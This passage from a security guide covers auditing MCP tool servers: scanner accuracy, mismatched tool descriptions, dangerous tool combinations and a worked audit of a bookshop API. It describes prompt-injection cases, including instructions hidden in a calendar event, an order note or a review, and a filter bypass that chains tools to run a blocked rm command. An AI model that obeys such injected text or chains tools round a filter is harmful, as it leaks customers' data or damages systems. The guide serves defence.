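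Precision can vary greatly between rules in the same scanner. Kraishan checked 294 findings from a pattern scanner by hand and judged 56% correct overall, including 93% of those for software dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% of those for command injection. A missing version is visible directly in the text, while the danger of command injection depends on whether a value later reaches a shell. A team can measure the precision of its own rules and let only the precise ones block a build.

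Kraishan also inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. The scanner had read about 249,000 files, so if the 120 were typical, it missed problems in roughly 4,000. By comparison, it reported 4,719 findings in total, many of them false. Because the estimate is based on only two misses, the true number of files with missed problems could be several times higher or lower.

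False alarms matter more when real problems are rare. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 with no known vulnerability of the kinds studied. Cisco's scanner flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 of the others, so 52% of its alarms were correct. If only 50 in every 1,000 servers were vulnerable, the same rates would produce about 13 correct alarms and about 234 false ones, so only about 5% of the alarms would be correct. The other scanner, MCPSafetyScanner, flagged more of the vulnerable servers (47) but also more of the others (56).

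A scanner that sees only the tool list has very little information to work with. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner had a recall of 15.9% on tampered servers and a false positive rate of 16.3%, so it was no more likely to raise an alarm on a tampered server than on an untampered one.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

An inaccurate description misleads the model and any check that relies on it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and found that 1,907 (9.9%) had descriptions that didn't match their code. Such tools appeared in 35% of the servers.

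The most common fault was a description of something the code didn't do. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on an exchange required the user to approve each order, but the code submitted it immediately. A static check that looked for approval wording would have passed this tool because of that false description. Another tool was described as running SQL queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but it ran any statement and saved the changes. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the main problem was a side effect missing from the description.

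Shi and colleagues' checker gives a language model a tool's description, its handler and the functions the handler calls. On a set of 400 tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked whether the description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were inconsistent, it found all of them, but 21% of its alarms were false. The checker therefore uses both questions, with a third prompt to settle disagreements. An auditor who asks a model whether a route is safe should also ask what harm the route could do, and compare the answers.

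The researchers report a recall of 97.5% for the full method, but the checker had flagged half of the 400 tools in their sample, compared with only about 11% of all the tools it examined. It missed five mismatches among the 200 sampled tools it had passed. At that rate, it would have missed about 380 among all the tools it passed, which would put its recall closer to 83%.

Ordinary scanners did much worse on the 197 real mismatches in this set. Semgrep flagged five of the tools, and Snyk's Agent Scan, built for tool servers, flagged 50. Tool annotations are no stronger evidence than descriptions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found in a census of 98,291 tools that a label often doesn't show that anyone chose it.

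### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Two tools can each pass an audit and still, when combined, complete the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. In the shop, `get_order` returns both a customer's address and the note they left with the order. If another tool, `ask_product_question`, posts questions on a public product page, an attacker could leave an order note instructing the agent to post recent customers' addresses there.

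A Model Context Protocol blog post describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar event. A calendar server delivered the text to the agent, which also had a tool for running code on the user's computer. The danger came from combining the two, so neither the calendar server's developer nor the code tool's developer could have found it by auditing their own server.

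A simple static check can record which of the three properties each tool has:

| Tool | Returns private data | Returns untrusted text | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `ask_product_question` | No | No | Yes |
| `search_products` | No | No | No |

If every column has at least one "yes", the list allows the combination. This check takes little effort and is worth running, but it will flag most useful tool lists. Comparing input and output types doesn't rule out many of these flags, because a model can copy text from almost any reply into almost any free-text argument.

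SCAN-MCP goes further by looking for specific sequences of tools. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judges whether the first could supply data to the second or enable it to run. Fixed rules then keep sequences of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a sensitive operation. In one example, a command tool blocks dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but an attacker can use a second tool to write a script containing `rm` and then run it with the command tool.

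Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of the 20 sequences that SCAN-MCP reported on the 100 servers. Running only the last tool in each sequence did not produce the harmful effect in any of the 19 cases, so the danger depended on the combination of tools.

SCAN-MCP's evaluation didn't measure how many dangerous sequences it missed. The pair stage uses only tool names and short summaries, so a misleading name or an incomplete summary can hide a link. None of the 20 sequences came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers accounted for 31% of the sequences reported in the full collection of 10,121 servers. SCAN-MCP also examines one server at a time, so it would miss the calendar attack.

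The number of combinations also limits such checks. An API converted into 300 tools has 89,700 ordered pairs, and checking them all would take about 11 hours and cost $37 at the speed and price Zha and colleagues measured. But there are nearly eight billion possible sequences of four different tools, so the checker has to discard most links early and will sometimes discard a real one.

Nobody can check every session in advance, so the client also needs a rule that applies while the agent works. The blog post quotes a suggestion that once an agent has read untrusted text, the client should either block any tool that could send data out or require a person to approve its use. In the shop, the agent could still answer a support worker's question about an order, but it couldn't post to the product page without approval.

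### Test calls, permission tests and human review

Test calls can reveal effects that aren't visible in the handler. The developer makes a staging copy of the application with invented customers, and replaces the payment and email services with stand-ins that only record requests. A test program then calls each tool, waits for background jobs to finish, and compares the database before and after. For the consent route, it might report:

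```text
POST /customers/4182/consent/withdraw
  customers    1 row changed
  addresses    3 rows deleted
  orders      12 rows deleted, 40 seconds later
```

The trigger and the program that reads the queue are now obvious. A test that stopped as soon as the reply arrived would have missed the deleted orders.

A test call shows only what happens with the arguments it used. Calling `batch_customers` with "view" doesn't test "delete", so the developer should test every listed action and try extreme values for amounts and limits. The staging copy also needs the same triggers, settings and plugins as the live site. Some servers are hard to test at all. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of 640 MCP servers on the public internet, ran its full set of live tests on only 414 of them.

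Permission tests repeat the calls with each kind of login. The developer should write down the expected results first, because it is easy to accept whatever the application does as intended. Here are some for an order that belongs to customer 4182:

| Request | Customer 4182 | Another customer | Trainee | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders/7731` | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| `POST /orders/7731/refund` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
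| `DELETE /customers/4182` | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

The test program should also check the database after each refusal, since a faulty handler can make the change and then return an error. To find cases like the trainee's refund, it should repeat every request through the tool server, using the credential the server will have in production.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) combines static filters with test calls to find tools that read files they shouldn't. The filters pick out likely candidates, and the test calls then try to make each one read a planted file outside its limits. If the file's contents appear in the reply, the fault is real. The shop could run a similar test by putting a unique fake address in one customer's record and searching for it in every reply to other customers.

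If a static check chooses which routes to test, however, its false negatives go untested too, so a person should review some of the routes it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose it passed 300 routes and a reviewer reads the handlers of 20 chosen at random. If one is dangerous, there are probably about 15 among the 300, and the team should review all 300. If none is dangerous, up to about 14% of the routes could still be, at the 95% confidence level. The reviewer should therefore read every handler that moves money, changes permissions or deletes records, and sample the rest at random.

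## A worked audit of a twelve-route shop API

An imaginary bookshop wants an assistant on its website that helps customers find books, fill a basket, and place and track orders. The assistant acts with the login of the customer using it. The bookshop's API has twelve routes, and a converter such as FastMCP would turn all of them into tools by default.

The auditor first checks that the API receives the customer's login. FastMCP doesn't pass it on by itself, so the developer has written code that attaches it to every request. FastMCP does forward most other headers from the incoming request, so the API must not identify customers by a header such as `X-Customer-Id`, which a caller could set to another customer's number.

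### What the routes do

The auditor then reads all twelve handlers and judges whether each route would be safe to expose without an approval step:

| No. | Route | What the handler does | Safe without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `GET /books` | Searches the public catalogue | Yes |
| 2 | `GET /books/{id}` | Returns a book's details and readers' reviews | Yes |
| 3 | `GET /orders/{id}` | Returns an order if it belongs to the customer | Yes |
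| 4 | `POST /orders` | Orders everything in the basket and charges the saved card | No, because it spends the customer's money |
| 5 | `POST /orders/{id}/refund` | Refunds the customer's order without checking that a refund is due | No, because a customer could keep the book and get the money back |
| 6 | `PUT /carts/{id}/items/{item_id}` | Sets the number of copies in the customer's basket | Yes |
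| 7 | `DELETE /carts/{id}/items/{item_id}` | Takes a book out of the customer's basket | Yes |
| 8 | `DELETE /customers/{id}` | Deletes the customer's account and order history | No, because nobody can restore them |
| 9 | `GET /tasks/purge-expired` | Deletes all customers' old baskets and unpaid orders | No, because one call affects everyone |
| 10 | `POST /auth/login` | Accepts an email address and password and returns a login token | No, because the password and token would enter the model's context |
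| 11 | `GET /internal/opening-hours` | Returns the opening hours for the screens in the shop | Yes |
| 12 | `POST /reports/query` | Runs any SQL statement on the shop's database | No, because it can read or change anyone's records |

The customer's login limits the damage from only some of these routes. It stops a customer from deleting another customer's account, but it doesn't protect the shop from the refund route, because the customer gains from a refund. The purge route doesn't check for a login, since its developer expected only a nightly job to call it. The report route checks that somebody has logged in, then runs the SQL with the shop's own database account, which can read every table.

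### How three simple rules score

Suppose the bookshop also runs a static check with three rules. They flag authentication paths, administrative or internal paths, and routes that use DELETE, PUT or PATCH. As in mcp-rampart, findings from the two path rules block the build and findings from the method rule don't. The table compares the results with the auditor's judgements, and adds a cruder rule that flags everything except GET:

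| What the check flags | Routes flagged | Precision | Recall | Unsafe routes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything that matches the three rules | 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 | 2/5 (40%) | 2/6 (33%) | 4, 5, 9, 12 |
| Blocking findings only | 10, 11 | 1/2 (50%) | 1/6 (17%) | 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 |
| Everything except GET | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 5/7 (71%) | 5/6 (83%) | 9 |

The three rules flag five routes, but only the account deletion and login routes are unsafe. The rules also flag two basket routes and the opening hours route, which are harmless.

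The blocking findings could do more harm than their scores suggest. A developer who acted only on them would remove the login and opening-hours routes, and the build would then pass. The assistant could no longer tell customers when the shop opens, but it could still refund orders, delete the customer's account, purge baskets and run SQL.

Flagging every non-GET route works much better here, but it misses the route that deletes every customer's data. Flagging all twelve routes would catch every unsafe one, with a precision of 6/12. That is the sensible choice for an API this small because one person can read all the handlers.

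The example deliberately includes routes that the rules misclassify, so its scores don't estimate how often such rules fail on real APIs. Renaming the purge route to `/admin/purge-expired` would raise the three rules' recall from 2/6 to 3/6 without making the API safer.

### The decisions

The auditor applies the decision procedure and records the results:

| Decision | Routes | Reason or condition |
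|---|---|---|
| Expose | 1, 2, 11 | The information is already public |
| Expose | 3, 6, 7 | Tests must show that customers can reach only their own orders and baskets |
| Gate | 4 | The customer confirms the books, the total and the delivery address |
| Replace | 5 | A new tool asks staff for a refund |
| Withhold | 8, 9, 10, 12 | The assistant's task doesn't need them |

Account deletion can stay off the tool list rather than be gated, because customers rarely want to close their accounts. When they do, the assistant can send them to the account page, which already requires them to re-enter their password.

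An approval step wouldn't make the refund route safe, because the person approving the refund would be the customer who receives it. The replacement, `request_refund`, takes an order number and a reason. It fetches the order with the customer's login, which fails if the order belongs to someone else, and then adds the request to the staff's queue.

Withholding the refund, purge and report routes doesn't repair them. Anyone who finds the purge route can call it from a browser, and a customer can send a refund request the same way. The auditor therefore reports all three faults to the routes' owners, who should fix them whether or not the shop launches the assistant.

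The current version of MCP has a standard way for the tool server to request confirmation of an order, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When the model calls `place_order`, the server returns a result of type `input_required` with a question for the customer. The client shows the question, then resends the original request with the answer. The bookshop's chat window has to take that answer from a button, because otherwise the model could supply it.

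The server also gives each question an identifier and stores the basket and total that the customer saw. If the basket or total has changed by the time the answer arrives, the server asks again. The identifier also serves as an idempotency key. The shop needs one because, in the current protocol, a client that loses its connection during a call has to resend the request as a new one.

Finally, the auditor looks at the tools together. Orders contain private data, and a reader's review could contain an injected instruction, so a way to send data out would complete the lethal trifecta. `request_refund` reaches only staff, and the customer sees the delivery address before `place_order` runs. The chat window must not load images from URLs that the model writes, because an injected instruction could make the model put the customer's address in a URL.

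### The allowlist

The allowlist for FastMCP contains the six routes that the converter may turn into tools:

```python
import re
from fastmcp.server.providers.openapi.routing import MCPType, RouteMap

EXPOSED = [
    ("GET", "/books"),
    ("GET", "/books/{id}"),
    ("GET", "/orders/{id}"),
    ("PUT", "/carts/{id}/items/{item_id}"),
    ("DELETE", "/carts/{id}/items/{item_id}"),
    ("GET", "/internal/opening-hours"),
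]

route_maps = [
    RouteMap(methods=[method], pattern=f"^{re.escape(path)}$",
             mcp_type=MCPType.TOOL)
    for method, path in EXPOSED
]
route_maps.append(RouteMap(mcp_type=MCPType.EXCLUDE))
```

The `^` and `$` make each pattern match a whole path, so `/orders/{id}` doesn't also match `/orders/{id}/refund`. `re.escape` makes characters such as the braces match literally. The last line excludes every other route.

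`POST /orders` isn't on the allowlist, because a generated tool would place the order without asking the user. The developer writes `place_order` and `request_refund` by hand, which brings the finished server to eight tools. The allowlist doesn't restrict what handwritten tools can call, so the auditor has to read their code.

The two basket routes share a path, so their tools need clearly different names. FastMCP's `mcp_names` setting lets the developer choose them, for example `set_basket_quantity` and `remove_from_basket`.

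### When the audit is finished

OWASP has a checklist of controls that an MCP server should have before deployment. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, a guide to using it, tells reviewers to pass an item only if somebody has implemented and verified it. A partly implemented control fails. By the same standard, the bookshop's audit is finished when all of these are true:

1. Every route in the application's route table has a decision, a reason and the name of the person who decided. No exposed route has an effect recorded as "unknown".
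2. The deployed server's tool list contains the eight approved tools and nothing else.
3. Tests with two customer accounts, run through the tool server, show that neither customer can read the other's orders or change the other's basket.
4. `place_order` charges the card only after the customer presses the button, and only once if the connection breaks.
5. The server refuses a call to a tool that isn't on the list, such as `delete_customer`.
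6. Every finding about an exposed route has a recorded exception with an owner and an expiry date.
7. Somebody has added a test route and a test tool on a separate branch and has seen the build fail both times.

The fifth test is necessary because a client may work from an old tool list. Clients can cache the list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). If the bookshop withdraws a tool in an emergency, some clients may keep offering it to the model until their cached copy expires.

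Once the allowlist is in place, the three rules produce only three findings about the generated tools, and all of them are false alarms. Each needs an exception:

| Route | Rule | Reason | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PUT /carts/{id}/items/{item_id}` | Method | Changes only the customer's own basket | Basket team | 30 June 2027 |
| `DELETE /carts/{id}/items/{item_id}` | Method | The customer can put the book back | Basket team | 30 June 2027 |
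| `GET /internal/opening-hours` | Internal path | Returns only public information | Website team | 30 June 2027 |

The build should warn the owner a few weeks before an exception expires and fail once it has expired. Existing programs may not support this. For example, oasdiff (2023), which compares OpenAPI descriptions, reads its exceptions from files of text patterns, so the bookshop would have to store the owners and dates elsewhere and write its own expiry check.

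### Comparing the lists on every build

The build needs to compare two lists, because an allowlist keeps a new route from changing the tool list. If a colleague adds `POST /gift-cards`, the server still has eight tools, but nobody has decided whether the assistant should sell gift cards. These tests cover both lists:

```python
def test_every_route_has_a_decision(api_routes, decisions):
    assert set(api_routes) == set(decisions)

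def test_tools_match_the_approved_list(tool_list, approved_tools):
    assert tool_list == approved_tools
```

`api_routes` comes from the application's route table, and `tool_list` comes from a test copy of the tool server. The decisions and the approved tools are in files beside the code, so any change to them has to go through code review. The tool comparison covers names, descriptions, schemas and annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol change list, servers should now return tools in a fixed order, so a reordered list should rarely cause a false alarm.

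GitHub does something similar for its own tool server. According to the project's testing guide, reproduced in Glama's *Testing*, the team stores a snapshot of each tool's schema, and a test fails and shows the difference if the schema changes. A developer who intended the change has to update the snapshot explicitly. pkg.go.dev's *toolsnaps* (2025) adds that a missing snapshot fails the automated build, while on a developer's own machine the test creates one. The test function checks one tool at a time, so it misses any tool that nobody wrote a test for, which a comparison of the whole list would include.

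GitHub also compares whole tool lists. Pkg Stats' *mcp-server-diff* describes a program that builds the old and new versions of a server, gets the tool list from each and reports what changed. *Why Diffing Your MCP Server Matters*, a post by the program's developer, says that GitHub's workflow does this on every proposed change for 18 configurations of its server, including read-only mode. During a large rewrite, it caught a mistake in how the server filtered groups of tools that tests and code review had missed. By default the program only reports differences, so a team that wants them to stop the build has to set `fail_on_diff`.

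DataStax, a database company, treats tool definitions like software dependencies. Its *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a file that contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of every definition. Any unapproved change to a definition fails the build. A weekly run also checks the outside servers that the project trusts, since their tools can change even when DataStax's code hasn't.

Comparing OpenAPI descriptions can also reveal new routes, but the comparison is usually set to catch only changes that would break programs already using the API, and a new route doesn't break them. SecurityScorecard's *Changelog*, which oasdiff generates, classifies new operations as non-breaking and safe for callers to ignore. A new `DELETE /customers/{id}` would therefore pass a check for breaking changes. The bookshop should instead use oasdiff's full comparison with `fail-on-diff` turned on.

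The same problem affects changes to existing tools. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, compared successive releases of 39 public tool servers. They found 580 changes to input schemas that kept every old call valid, 412 of which also let the tool accept arguments or values it had previously rejected. At least 76 of the 580 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. In one release, for example, a tool for running commands gained an argument for choosing the program that interprets them. If the bookshop's `set_basket_quantity` gained an optional `price` argument, old calls would still work, but a customer could ask the assistant to lower a book's price.

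Requiring approval for every change to a definition would have meant 2,004 approvals for the tools in the study, 807 of them for changes to descriptions or titles alone. The researchers' own rule, which requires approval only when a tool might accept something new, reduced the total to 645. They warn that even this many could lead people to approve changes without reading them. The bookshop has only eight tools of its own, so it can review every change, including new descriptions, which affect how the model uses a tool. A company that depends on dozens of outside servers might prefer the narrower rule.

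Neither company should expect the client to catch such changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients, software kits and scanners, and found none that prompts the user to approve a tool again when its schema widens, though they couldn't determine what two of them do.

### Changes that need a fresh review

A tool can become dangerous even if its entry in the list stays the same. The bookshop therefore reviews a route again when its handler or the assistant's credential changes, or when someone adds or alters a tool that the assistant can use alongside it.

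*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes a changed handler in DBHub, a tool server for databases. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 ran a call that changed a database, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The tool's description and schema were identical in both versions. If a team rolled back to the older version to avoid another bug, it would reintroduce the fault, and comparing tool lists would not reveal it. The bookshop can store a fingerprint of each exposed handler and of the shop's own functions that it calls, and require a review when a fingerprint changes.

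A new release can also change the meaning of a call that is waiting for approval. If a call to GitHub's `create_repository` tool leaves out the privacy setting, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Kim and Kang showed that a call written for version 1.4 could reach version 1.3 after a rollback and request a public repository instead. When the bookshop deploys a new version, it should discard any unanswered order confirmations and ask those customers again.

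A tool's behaviour can change without a change to its code. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to give different responses, although the researchers had kept the servers' version numbers fixed. A different response isn't necessarily dangerous, but it is a reason to repeat the permission tests and test calls on a schedule, perhaps weekly, as well as after each release.

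A change of credential can invalidate the audit even if the API and the tools stay the same. Suppose the bookshop wants the assistant to answer questions about orders placed without an account, and a developer gives it a staff login. `GET /orders/{id}` then returns anybody's order to any customer who types a number. NHIMG, an industry group that works on the identities of software and AI agents, recommends treating an earlier approval as invalid when a tool's downstream permissions change. Build checks may miss this change because the login is usually in the deployment settings. The tool server can check its credential's role at start-up and withhold the order tool unless the role is "customer".

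Connecting another server to the assistant can complete the lethal trifecta. For example, the marketing team might add one with a tool for emailing book recommendations to friends. The bookshop's own tool list wouldn't change, so the stored list has to cover every server the assistant connects to. Whoever runs the assistant should own the stored list, since the marketing team has no reason to know what readers can write in a review.
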